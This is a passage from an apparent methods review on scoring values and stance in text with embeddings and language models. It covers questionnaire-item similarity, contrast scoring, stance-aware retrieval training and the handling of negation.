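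A toy example helps show what the repairs below can and can't do. In it, each embedding is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a part of length 4 that all sentences share, a topic part of length 3, and a stance part of length 1 that points one way for support and the opposite way for opposition. The table compares four texts with a questionnaire item that supports tradition. The lengths are invented, and real embeddings do not split this cleanly.

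| Text | Similarity to the item | The same, with the shared part removed | Similarity to the item minus similarity to its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports tradition | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.08 |
| Discusses tradition neutrally | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Opposes tradition | 0.92 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Is about something else | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

The first column gives the CCR scores. The text that opposes tradition scores far above the unrelated text and only slightly below the supportive one.

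### Rewriting items and flipping signs

The simplest fix is to reword reverse-keyed items so that they are no longer reversed. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which groups similar items to shorten questionnaires, rephrases reverse-keyed items positively before embedding them. In another study, described by Yanitski and Westbury, researchers changed "I don't talk a lot" to "I talk a lot" and noted that the rewording may have altered what the items mean.

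Rewriting the items so that they all point the same way suits that purpose, but it doesn't help with scoring texts, because the people who wrote the texts may still disagree with the items. Rewriting an atheist's forum posts as positively phrased statements about religion, for example, would make it impossible to measure the atheist's values from them.

The second repair multiplies the embedding of each reverse-keyed item by −1, imitating the way psychologists reverse the answers to such items. Raw answers to opposite items correlate negatively, so reversing one set makes the correlation positive, as it should be for two items that measure the same trait. But the embeddings of opposite items start with a positive similarity, so flipping one turns 0.58 into −0.58, and the items then appear to measure opposite traits.

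Flipping an embedding's sign also changes its similarity to everything else. Yanitski and Westbury point out that a flipped embedding points away from the item's whole topic rather than towards the opposite claim. In their data, flipping did not improve the match between item similarities and the raw answers of 874,434 people, and it worsened the match with reverse-scored answers. In an earlier study they cite, flipping improved recovery of the intended traits for one personality inventory and worsened it for another.

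For scoring a text, sign-flipping makes more sense. Since cos(x, −r) = −cos(x, r), a CCR score with flipped items is

[Σ cos(text, ordinary items) − Σ cos(text, reverse-keyed items)] / n

With equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, the similarity that all sentences share cancels out, and the score is half of the difference in the last column of the table. With eight ordinary and two reverse-keyed items, 60% of the shared similarity would remain in the score. But this approach needs reverse-keyed items about the value in question, and the standard value questionnaires have none because their items describe people who hold each value.

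### Subtracting the questionnaire's average

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, proposed a repair that needs neither reverse-keyed items nor further training. Their method is called SQuID, short for Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials. It subtracts the average of all n item embeddings from each one:

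e′ᵢ = eᵢ − ē, where ē = (1/n) × Σ eⱼ

This removes whatever the items have in common, and the remaining similarities can be negative. Pellert and colleagues tried it on a version of Schwartz's questionnaire with 57 items for 19 values. They compared the similarity of each pair of values in the embeddings with the correlation between people's answers, pooled over 49 countries. Across the 171 pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for 55% of the variation in the human data.

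SQuID also widened the range of similarities on three personality questionnaires. On one of them, the range for their best model grew from 0.23 to 0.92. Pellert and colleagues regard a wide range as a sign that embeddings capture opposition between items as well as likeness. The arithmetic gives a reason to be careful with this reading. After the subtraction, the embeddings add up to zero, so

0 = |Σ e′ᵢ|² = Σ |e′ᵢ|² + Σ e′ᵢ · e′ⱼ (over all i ≠ j)

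The first sum on the right is positive, so the second must be negative. This means SQuID produces negative similarities for any questionnaire whose items aren't all identical, even if none of them oppose each other. If the embeddings have equal lengths after the subtraction, the average cosine between different items is exactly −1/(n − 1). Three items about bread, engines and tax forms, for example, would have an average cosine of −0.5. A negative similarity therefore shows only that two items are less alike than is typical for that questionnaire, not that they disagree.

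The correlation of 0.74 is still impressive, because negative similarities fell largely where Schwartz's theory expects conflict. For example, the items for power were far from those for universalism. But these are conflicts between different values, which also differ in topic. The questionnaire contains no statements from people who reject tradition, so the test can't show whether SQuID would distinguish such statements from those of people who embrace it. In the toy table, removing the shared part lowers the unrelated text's similarity to 0 but leaves the opposing text's at 0.80.

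Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet handle reverse-keyed items and that it is unclear what reversing an embedding would mean. They suggest computing separate average embeddings for ordinary and reverse-keyed items, then subtracting each average from the embeddings in its group. This might make the problem worse, because if the embeddings in each group share a component that reflects stance, the subtraction would remove that too.

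### Subtracting similarity to opposed sentences

*Contrast scoring* compares a text with both sides. The researcher writes one set of sentences that express the value, Q⁺, and another set that express its opposite, Q⁻, and computes

contrast(D) = score(D, Q⁺) − score(D, Q⁻)

This is the only score in the toy table that gets every sign right. Its weakness is that the whole signal is 0.08, so the two sets of sentences have to match in everything except stance. If the opposed sentences are longer, more formal or about slightly different things, the score will also reflect those differences, which can easily be larger than 0.08.

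Some researchers draw an axis between two opposites and measure how far along it a text lies. This is nearly the same as subtracting the text's similarity to one opposite from its similarity to the other. If the text x and the opposites a and o are embeddings of length 1, the difference cos(x, a) − cos(x, o) equals x · (a − o), which is the position of x along the axis from o to a, up to a constant factor. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) builds such axes from opposed anchor words and describes the position of a person's text as an indicator of "expressed construct salience".

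An axis can order texts well if its two ends differ in the quality being measured. On an axis from "anxious" to "calm", Yanitski and Westbury found that "I am relaxed most of the time" came closest to the calm end, scoring 0.82 on a scale from 0 (the word "anxious") to 1 ("calm"). The lowest items scored between 0.28 and 0.42. However, anxiety and calm are both things people report about themselves. An axis from "tradition" to "novelty" would mostly separate texts about old customs from texts about new experiences, so a complaint about old customs would land at the tradition end. An axis for stance has to run between two statements on the same topic, such as "we should keep the old customs" and "we should drop the old customs".

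### The Ottoman court records

Mutaf and colleagues used contrast scoring on 54,670 records from 21 Istanbul courts, written between 1513 and 1911. They measured honor, individualism and collectivism with 47 questionnaire items, which they translated into Ottoman Turkish. For each item, they added five sentences aligned with its meaning and five opposed to it, citing Teitelbaum and Simchon's guide *Neural text embeddings in psychological research* (2025) for this approach. They also trained three embedding models on the court records by matching each record with its one-sentence summary.

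Three annotators with training in Ottoman history labeled 440 records, which the team kept out of the training data. At least two annotators found honor in 31 records, individualism in 368 and collectivism in 84. The table shows AUC for contrast scores that treat each record as a whole. For the language model prompted to label records, it shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of present cases and the share of absent cases that the model labeled correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures, but they are not strictly comparable.

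| Scorer | Honor | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general-purpose embedding model for each construct | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| OTA-BERTurk, trained on the records | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| OTA-XLM-RoBERTa, trained on the records | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| OTA-EmbeddingGemma-2, trained on the records | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| BERTurk, not trained on the records | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
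| Qwen 3.8 27B, prompted without examples | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, prompted with examples | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

No model did well on all three constructs, and some ranked the records worse than chance. Mutaf and colleagues also report that changing how a record is scored, for example by taking its highest sentence score instead of embedding the whole record, can reverse the ranking for a construct. The human labels have limits too. For collectivism, the annotators agreed on only 55% of records, and one of them used the label 205 times while the other two used it 29 and 73 times. Honor had so few positive cases that the 0.80 could plausibly be anything from 0.71 to 0.89.

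Skill at matching topics did not carry over to measuring constructs. OTA-EmbeddingGemma-2 was the best of the three trained models at finding the right record for a summary, ranking it first among 5,272 candidates about 92% of the time. But it performed close to chance on individualism and collectivism.

The ten records that scored highest for individualism were all deeds freeing an enslaved person, and those that scored highest for collectivism were mostly religious endowments. Mutaf and colleagues find both patterns conceptually coherent, since freeing someone turns property into a legal person and an endowment turns private wealth into a shared institution. But deeds of freedom also dominated the top of the honor ranking, and the team warns that the honor score may reflect formulaic legal language about status, freedom and piety.

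The study can't show whether contrast scoring detects stance, because the annotators labeled only whether a construct was present. A contrast score that works properly may agree less with these labels. If a record describes people who scorned their family's reputation, annotators could reasonably mark honor as present, while the contrast score should be low or negative. A test of direction would need separate labels for records that uphold honor and records that reject it.

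### Training on matched opposing texts

The repairs so far leave the embedding model unchanged. The alternative is to train the model on pairs of texts that share a topic but disagree. Yanitski and Westbury describe an early attempt in which two psychologists retrained a model on about 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labeled for contradiction, and gave contradictory pairs a negative target similarity. After further training on survey data, the model predicted negative correlations between questionnaire items, but too few. It predicted positive correlations for 67% of pairs, compared with 59% in people's answers.

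Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) ran a more direct test in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*. They gave embedding models a query made up of an instruction, such as "Find arguments supporting", followed by a claim, and had the models rank arguments by cosine similarity. Each argument then falls into one of four types. The examples here use the claim that families should keep their old customs.

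| Type | Topic | Stance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Right | Right | "Old customs give children a sense of belonging." |
| Hard negative | Right | Wrong | "Old customs stop children from thinking for themselves." |
| Semi-hard negative | Wrong | Right | "Bike lanes are worth building because they prevent accidents." |
| Easy negative | Wrong | Wrong | "Bike lanes are a waste because they slow down buses." |

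The semi-hard negative has the right stance in the sense that it supports its own claim. The hard negative is a matched opposing text.

Without further training, none of the three models tested was reliable. The best was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which also gave every pair of personality items a positive similarity. On arguments held out from training, 39.7% of its results addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. If supporting and attacking arguments were equally common, a system that ignored stance would take the wrong side about half the time, so the instruction helped only a little.

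Sparacino and colleagues then trained the models on sets of three texts: a query, an argument on the requested side and a matched opposing argument. Wrong-side results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 39.7% to 2%. The other two models, Instructor-XL and BGE-Large, ended at 9.4% and 8.8%. This shows that embeddings can represent stance, but that the usual training does little to make them do so.

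A common way to improve search results is to add a *reranker*, a model that reads the query and each document together and reorders the list. A reranker can compare the claim and the argument word by word, but an off-the-shelf one lowered the untrained Qwen model's error only from 39.7% to 38.5%. When Sparacino and colleagues added the reranker to the trained model, the error rose from 2% to 35.3%, undoing most of the improvement from training.

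### Topical collapse

Training on opposing texts made the models better at finding supporting or attacking arguments but worse at finding arguments about the right claim. Sparacino and colleagues call this *topical collapse*. On a separate set of arguments generated by GPT-5, the share of semi-hard negatives in the results rose from 5.6% to 12.9% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and from 7.5% to 22.6% for Instructor-XL.

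The loss formula suggests that this happens because the positive and the matched opposing text always share a topic in this training, so the model can't use topic to choose between them. Topic still helps the model distinguish the positive from other texts in the batch, but the hardest comparisons all depend on stance.

To see which words the models relied on, Sparacino and colleagues removed the words of each query one at a time. For a query Q, a document D and a word w, they measured the change

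Δ(w) = cos(Q without w, D) − cos(Q, D)

From these changes they computed two measures. *Relative claim sensitivity* is the sum of |Δ(w)| over the words of the claim, divided by the sum over all words of the query. It measures how much of the model's response depends on the topic. *Directional impact* is the average signed Δ(w) over stance words such as "supporting" and "attacking".

Directional impact should be positive for a matched opposing text. If the query asks for attacks on old customs and the document defends them, removing "attacking" from the query removes the reason to reject the document, so the similarity should rise. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it rose by only 0.036 on average before training and by 0.238 after. For arguments on the requested side, it fell by 0.199 after training. Relative claim sensitivity also dropped with training, from 75.2% to 64%.

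The 75.2% is hard to interpret by itself, since a long claim gets a large share of the total because it has more words. The drop is more informative because it compares the same model before and after training. The researchers also caution that removing a word can make a query ungrammatical, which might change the similarity for reasons unrelated to meaning.

To fix this, they changed the mix of negative training examples to one third matched opposing texts, one third semi-hard examples and one third easy ones. They also replaced half of the matched opposing texts with ones generated by a language model, which rewrote arguments to accept the facts but deny that they supported the claim, changing as few words as possible. The average word overlap between the two sides rose from 9% to 59%, which left the embedding model fewer superficial cues to learn from.

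Results on new data depended on the model. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, training on opposing texts alone had cut wrong-side results from 33.5% to 3.9%, with 11.7% semi-hard negatives. Mixed training lowered semi-hard negatives to 9.8%, and the artificial arguments lowered them further to 7.8%, while the model stayed sensitive to stance. For Instructor-XL, mixed training cut semi-hard negatives from 10.1% to 5.1%, but wrong-side results rose again, from 17.5% to 31.4%. BGE-Large showed a similar trade-off. Sparacino and colleagues suspect that these two weaker models lack the capacity to represent both topic and stance well.

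Combining the trained models with an older search method that matches keywords helped with specialized medical arguments, where rare terms matter, and raised the share of correct results from 69% to 72.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But keyword matching ignores stance, and giving it more weight returned more arguments for the wrong side.

To adapt the method for scoring values, a researcher could write a claim such as "people should follow their family's customs", embed it once with an instruction to find support and once with an instruction to find attacks, and take the difference between the two embeddings' similarities to the text. The scores might work well on essays and debates, but it is less clear that they would work on the candle sentence, because the training data consist of explicit arguments for and against a claim, and the writer of that sentence isn't arguing for anything.

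### Two embedding measures and a judge

A researcher without labels for stance might compute two different embedding scores and check whether they agree. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, provide unusually good data for judging how informative such agreement is. They had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds about one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants rated their agreement with the statement before and after the debate.

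The team scored the stance of all 1,209 participant turns in three ways. GPT-5.5 rated each turn's agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. The other two scores were the turn's position on an axis between opposing statements about the topic. One came from StanceAware-SBERT, an embedding model tuned for stance, and the other from a general-purpose OpenAI model.

| Pair of measures | Correlation over 1,209 turns |
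|---|---|
| Judge and StanceAware-SBERT | 0.55 |
| Judge and OpenAI embeddings | 0.65 |
| StanceAware-SBERT and OpenAI embeddings | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues also checked the scores against participants' own reports, though many papers would have accepted correlations like these as good evidence that all three scores measure stance. For each person, they compared the change in stance score between the first and third rounds with the change in self-reported agreement. Changes in the judge's scores were significantly, though modestly, related to changes in the self-reports, but changes in the embedding scores were not significantly related to them.

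The difference between a significant and a nonsignificant correlation doesn't prove that the judge is better, and any method's measure of change between two short messages is noisy. Self-reports are imperfect too, because participants chose from only six levels of agreement. But they are the only one of the four measures that doesn't come from the text, and the embedding scores didn't match them.

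The embedding axes also worked much better on social media than on surveillance. To check them, Liu and colleagues compared the chatbot's turns, which argue for the target position, with the participants' first turns, which mostly argue against it. The two groups were 1.42 standard deviations apart on the social media axis but only 0.37 apart on the surveillance axis. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random chatbot turn would score higher than a random first turn from a participant about 84% of the time on social media and 60% of the time on surveillance, where guessing would give 50%. The team standardized the scores within each topic, which puts them on a common scale but can't make the weaker axis more accurate.

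Agreement between measures, or *convergent validity*, is good evidence only if the measures could err independently. As Yanitski and Westbury note, the classic definition in psychology requires independent methods. Two embedding models trained on similar text with similar objectives are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose 30% of the variation in each model's scores comes from stance, 45% from wording that affects both models alike, and 25% from unrelated noise. The two sets of scores would correlate at 0.75, although neither mainly measures stance. If 80% of the variation in a judge's scores came from stance and 20% from unrelated noise, they would correlate with each model's scores at only 0.49. These invented numbers show how the two worst measures of stance could agree best, producing a pattern much like the one in the table.

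The correlation between the two embedding models was the highest of the three. The model tuned for stance agreed less with the judge than the general-purpose model did, though one would expect it to agree more if the tuning had worked on these topics.

Another result from the study shows that a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in people. Participants' scores on a toxicity classifier fell sharply over the three rounds, which suggested that they had become much less hostile. The decline disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced topic words such as "stupid" with neutral phrases. The scores had fallen because participants stopped repeating the statement that social media makes people stupid. The team did not report a similar check for the embedding axes, which the same shift in vocabulary could have affected.

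This might explain why all three measures agreed about the average participant. Each showed participants moving towards the chatbot's position over the rounds, and moving more slowly on surveillance than on social media. The self-reports also showed that people were persuaded on average, so the embedding scores had the direction right. But the scores did not identify which people had changed their minds, and the self-reports showed no difference between the two topics.

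## Negation

The simplest way to oppose a value is to say "not", as in sentence C: "We should not keep the customs our grandparents handed down." Sentence B makes the same point with the verb "drop". Most research on negation deals with "not" and a few similar words. A scorer trained to handle those words will get C right but will still count B as support for tradition.

### Ways of turning a value down

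Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, divide negation into two families. In one, an operator such as "not", "except" or "un-" attaches to a word or clause and reverses its meaning. In the other, the negation comes from a word's own meaning. Verbs like "refuse" and "deny" are negative by themselves (implicit negation), while "keep" and "drop" are opposites only as a pair (contrasting negation). The researchers also describe negated attitudes and double negation but leave them out of the taxonomy. Hedging should be treated separately because it weakens a claim without reversing it.

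| Way | Example | "No", "not" or "never"? | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentential negation | "We should not keep the customs." | Yes | −1 |
| Contrasting verb | "We should drop the customs." | No | −1 |
| Implicit negation | "I refuse to keep the customs." | No | −1 |
| Prefix or suffix | "Keeping the customs is pointless." | No | −1 |
| Exception | "Keep all the customs except the dowry." | No | +1 for most customs |
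| Limited quantity | "Some customs are not worth keeping." | Yes | Unclear |
| Negated attitude | "I don't think we should keep the customs." | Yes | Usually −1 |
| Double negation | "I don't dislike the customs." | Yes | Weakly positive |
| Hedging | "Perhaps we should keep the customs." | No | Weakly positive |

The negated attitude has two readings. Literally, it means only that the speaker lacks the opinion that we should keep the customs, so T would be 0. In ordinary conversation, it means that the speaker thinks we should not keep them. Petcu and colleagues give a similar example, "It is not likely that the Yankees will win", where "not" can apply to either the likelihood or the winning.

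Exceptions differ from other kinds of negation because they remove something from a set. A writer who wants to keep every custom except the dowry is mostly a traditionalist. Someone who says that some customs are not worth keeping may love all the others, but someone who says that no custom is worth keeping rejects them all.

Opposition without a negation word seems to be common. Petcu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort 225 pairs from NevIR, a search benchmark built specifically to test negation. Only 79 pairs, or 35%, relied on sentential negation. Another 54 used prefixes or suffixes, 44 used implicit negation, 17 were of other kinds, and in 31 the model found no negation. The labels are imperfect (the same procedure reached an F1 of about 0.87 on the team's own data), and people arguing about values may use a different mix. They can also oppose a custom without any of these devices, such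 as by writing that the harvest procession blocks the road and bores the children.

Suppose 60 of 100 texts support tradition and 40 oppose it, so that average endorsement is +0.20. A scorer that ignores stance gives 1.00. If 35% of the opposing texts use "not" and a negation rule correctly reverses the sign of all 14, the average drops to 0.72, which is still far too high because the other 26 opposing texts are counted as support.

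Negation words also appear in many texts that reject nothing. For example, "We must never forget the old customs" supports tradition. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, cite estimates that over 28% of sentences in books and about 9% in Wikipedia contain negation.

### Flipping the sign within a window

The usual way to handle negation with a word list is a *negation window*. For each hit, the program checks a fixed number of preceding words, and if one of them is a negation word, the hit counts as −1 instead of +1. The table uses the earlier tradition list (custom\* and grandparent\*) and a window of five words.

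| Sentence | Score | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| "We should not keep the customs our grandparents handed down." | −2/10 = −0.20 | −1 |
| "This is not nostalgia: our grandparents' customs hold the village together." | −2/11 = −0.18 | +1 |
| "We should not forget the customs our grandparents handed down." | −2/10 = −0.20 | +1 |
| "The customs our grandparents handed down are not worth keeping." | +2/10 = +0.20 | −1 |

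The window works on the first sentence, which is C. It fails on the second because of *scope*, the part of a sentence whose meaning the negation changes. The scope of "not" ends at "nostalgia", but the window reaches past the colon and flips both hits. A program that stops at punctuation would avoid this mistake but would still get the third sentence wrong, because "not" and "forget" together express support, and the fourth, because "not" comes after the hits.

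Changing the length of the window replaces one error with another. With a window of three words instead of five, the program would flip "customs" in sentence C but miss "grandparents", and the score would be zero. A longer window includes more of the words that a negation affects, but also more that it doesn't.

Finding the negation words is the easier part. Tan and Blanco mention an older system that reached an F1 of 0.91 on this task using simple word features. They compiled 214 cues for their own work. A program still has to classify "absence" as negative but not "attention", and treat "no longer" as a single cue.

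The five-word window raises the list's AUC for detecting endorsement in the six example sentences from 0.44 to 0.56. The entire gain comes from C, and B still ties with A for the top score. This may be part of why Ponizovskiy and colleagues gained nothing on average when they adjusted their value dictionary for words such as "not" and "but".

### How close a sentence is to its negation

Embedding models work without a list of cues, but they tend to place a sentence very close to its negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original. One widely used model gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity to the original of only 0.82, and gave the original's negation 0.94. Eight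 of nine models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

Cao then ran the comparison on a whole benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, which means roughly equivalent but with some important information missing or different, the negation was closer to the first sentence than the partner sentence was in 52% of cases. Adding a "not" therefore had much the same effect on measured similarity as a missing detail. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, the negation was closer in about 23% of cases.

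Cao's repair leaves the embedding model alone and changes how much each dimension counts. Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions, one from each dimension k of the embedding. For a set of training examples, Cao measured how much more each dimension contributes to the similarity between a text and its paraphrase than to that between the text and its negation. If v̄ₖ is the average difference, rescaled so that the largest is 1, the weight of dimension k is

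wₖ = exp(a × v̄ₖ) / Σ exp(a × v̄ᵢ)

The constant a controls the strength of the repair. At a = 0, all dimensions count equally, which gives the ordinary cosine. Larger values of a give more weight to dimensions that separate paraphrases from negations.

With the new weights, eight general-purpose models ranked the paraphrase above the negation in 81.9% of cases, up from 77.3%. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.866 to 0.857. A researcher can avoid this drop by keeping the original embeddings for questions about topic and using the weights only for questions about stance.

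The same weights helped much less on SemAntoNeg, a harder benchmark that combines negation with opposites, so that a model has to recognize that "not bad" is close to "good". Cao found that they raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Learning about "not" evidently taught the models little about opposites. Weights learned from just 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised accuracy on the remaining ones from 59.2% to 73.7%.

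### Retraining on negated and hedged sentences

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) retrained the model itself. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite sentences in six ways. Four negated the sentence by negating the verb, adding a word like "no" or "never", adding a prefix or suffix, or replacing the main verb with an opposite or negative word. The other two hedged it, for example by adding "reportedly". After filtering, they had about 31,000 original sentences and 248,000 training examples. Training moved each original sentence's representation closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negations.

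HedgeMPNet is a retrained version of the embedding model MPNet. MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After retraining, the similarity fell to 0.39 for the hoax sentence and rose to 0.85 for the "no doubt" sentence. This is a good result for measuring stance, because the hoax sentence is the one that disagrees, even though only the "no doubt" sentence contains a negation word.

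| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: search with negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: search with exclusions | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| M3-Counterfactual: altered medical claims | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average over 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each test item in NevIR has two documents and two queries that differ in negation, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing scores 25%. MPNet did worse than that because a model that ignores negation tends to rank the same document first both times, and so gets one query wrong. HedgeMPNet did much better but still failed on most pairs.

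The average understates the losses in search and clustering, which depend on topic. Both fell by about seven points, while classification improved, especially for sentiment. On a smaller set of general tests, search fell further when the training left out the hedged examples, dropping from 48.5 to 30.9, compared with 34.6 when it included them. Petcu and colleagues found a more extreme drop when they trained another embedding model on negation data for 20 rounds. Between the first round and the last, its NevIR accuracy rose from 38% to 55%, but its score on ordinary search, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.26 to 0.01.

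The variety of the negations seems to have mattered more than their number. NegMPNet, a version of the same base model retrained on about 80,000 sentence pairs with simple negation of the main verb, reached only 18.1% on NevIR. HedgeMPNet's training method still did better when Truong and colleagues cut their data to a similar size. Tan and Blanco found a related pattern when they trained models to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain negation. BERT-large's accuracy on questions about negated passages rose from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on prefixes and suffixes, but only to 48.3% after training on single words such as "not".

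Researchers measuring values should be careful with how HedgeMPNet treats hedges. Truong and colleagues deliberately kept hedged sentences close to the originals, so "perhaps we should keep the customs" will score almost the same as "we should keep the customs". The score has the right sign but doesn't reflect the weaker endorsement. Their list of hedging words also includes "doubtful", "unlikely" and "questionable". "It is doubtful that we should keep the customs" is a polite rejection, but training may have led the model to treat such sentences as near-agreement.

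### Negation that an embedding contains but the similarity ignores

Reweighting the existing dimensions of an embedding cannot add missing information about negation, so Cao's weights could help only because the embeddings already contained it. Ordinary cosine similarity gives this information too little influence.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, examined the same problem in CLIP, a model that embeds images and short texts so that a caption lands near a matching picture. They compared how CLIP ranks photographs for "a dog" and "no dog", and for many other objects. The two rankings were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.94. For queries such as "no dog", the chance that a photo without the object outscored one with it was only 11%. For five fine-tuned versions of CLIP, most of them trained specifically on negation, the figure was between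 9% and 19%.

Yet negation did change the text embeddings. For each object, the researchers subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X". The difference was 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in similar directions for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. When the researchers ranked photos using only this difference, photos without the object ranked higher 70% of the time.

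A little arithmetic shows how a difference of that size can have so little effect. For two embeddings a and b of length 1, |a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b). If the difference has length 0.31, the cosine is

1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95

A phrase and its negation can have a similarity of 0.95 even if adding "not" consistently shifts the embedding in the same direction by almost a third of its length. High similarity therefore doesn't show that the model failed to encode the word.

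Giving the direction more weight helps in some cases. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of a query's embedding that the object words couldn't account for, the result for simple negation rose from 11–12% to about 66%. This didn't help with "neither A nor B", because the amplified part favored photos containing both objects.

Taking negation out of the embedding gave better results. A language model splits the query into objects and marks which ones should be absent. CLIP then estimates the probability p that each object is present, and for an object that should be absent the program uses 1 − p. This method ranked photos without the object higher 89% of the time.

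The study makes it more plausible that the embeddings used by text-only scorers contain stance information, and that a classifier trained on them could find it where cosine similarity fails. Cao's results support this more directly because they come from text models. But the 31% figure describes CLIP's embeddings of short phrases about objects, so we can't infer from it how long such a direction is in a sentence-embedding model, or whether "drop the customs" and "the customs are pointless" would share it.

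The 1 − p step doesn't work for values. A photo either contains a dog or doesn't, so a low probability of a dog is good evidence for "no dog". But a text with low similarity to "we should keep the customs" may oppose the customs, or it may be about something unrelated, such as tax forms. The idea of handling the subject and the operator in separate steps still applies.

### Language models that read the whole text

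A model that reads a claim and a text together can connect a "not" to the words it applies to, which comparing two finished embeddings can't do. Truong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model with no special training for negation, scored 74.0% on NevIR, compared with 40.6% for HedgeMPNet. Further training on their negated and hedged sentences raised Llama's score to 78.1% but lowered its score on grade-school math problems by about eight points.

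Language models used to be much worse at handling negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2023 study of GPT-3 and similar models found that they often ignored negation and that larger models could be less sensitive to it than smaller ones. Training models to follow instructions eased the problem.

Simple negation now gives good models of modest size little trouble. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models a statement such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. Their account of the task closely resembles R × T:

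result = m × p₁ × p₂

Here m is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. Each p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of +1 means true, −1 means false, and 0 means undetermined.

On matching pairs, the open model Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time when given one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted its preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. This suggests that it would read sentence C correctly almost every time.

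Some models of this size are less reliable. Of the seven that Doan and colleagues tested, four got fewer than 60% right when the statement and the claim described different events. The correct answer in those cases is "can't be determined", however many negations the sentences contain. A value scorer with this weakness would assign a stance to off-topic texts. The test sentences were very simple, with proper names and a single verb, and the researchers left out quantified statements such as "not every custom is worth keeping".

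Models do much worse when they have to produce an answer to a negated question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

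These error rates don't measure how often a model would mislabel a text. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question that requires the model to come up with an alternative, while a scorer only has to choose a label. The results are still a good reason to avoid negated instructions. "Does the writer support, oppose or take no side on tradition?" is a safer prompt than "Which values does the writer not support?" Warnings in the prompt may help too. In *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana, 2025), prompts with a warning or an assigned persona raised overall accuracy on negation tasks by up to 3.17 percentage points.

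Negation also affects studies that measure a model's values by asking for its opinion. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that the people involved "should" or "should not" take some action. They counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. By this measure, four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time when asked about "should" and 77% of the time when asked about "should not".

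The models mostly rejected whichever statement they were given, disagreeing with "they should" 76% of the time and with "they should not" 77% of the time. Someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required could coherently reject both, but human coders found only one explicit judgment of that kind in 198 responses.

Commercial models were mostly steadier, though some also shifted substantially. Agreement between models fell from 73% with "should" to 59% with "should not". A researcher who had used only one wording would have reported that the small models oppose these actions or that they favor them, depending on the wording.

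## Stance detection and scoring in two steps

People reject values in too many ways to list. Researchers in *stance detection* therefore train a classifier on texts that people have labeled for stance. The classifier takes a text and a target and outputs "support", "oppose" or "neutral". If the target is a value, the output is an estimate of T, the author's stance.

### The task and its datasets

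*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) presented stance detection as a competition, and researchers still use its data. The dataset contains 4,870 tweets about six targets: atheism, concern about climate change, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion and Donald Trump. At least eight people read each tweet and judged whether its writer supported the target, opposed it, was neutral or gave no clue about their stance.

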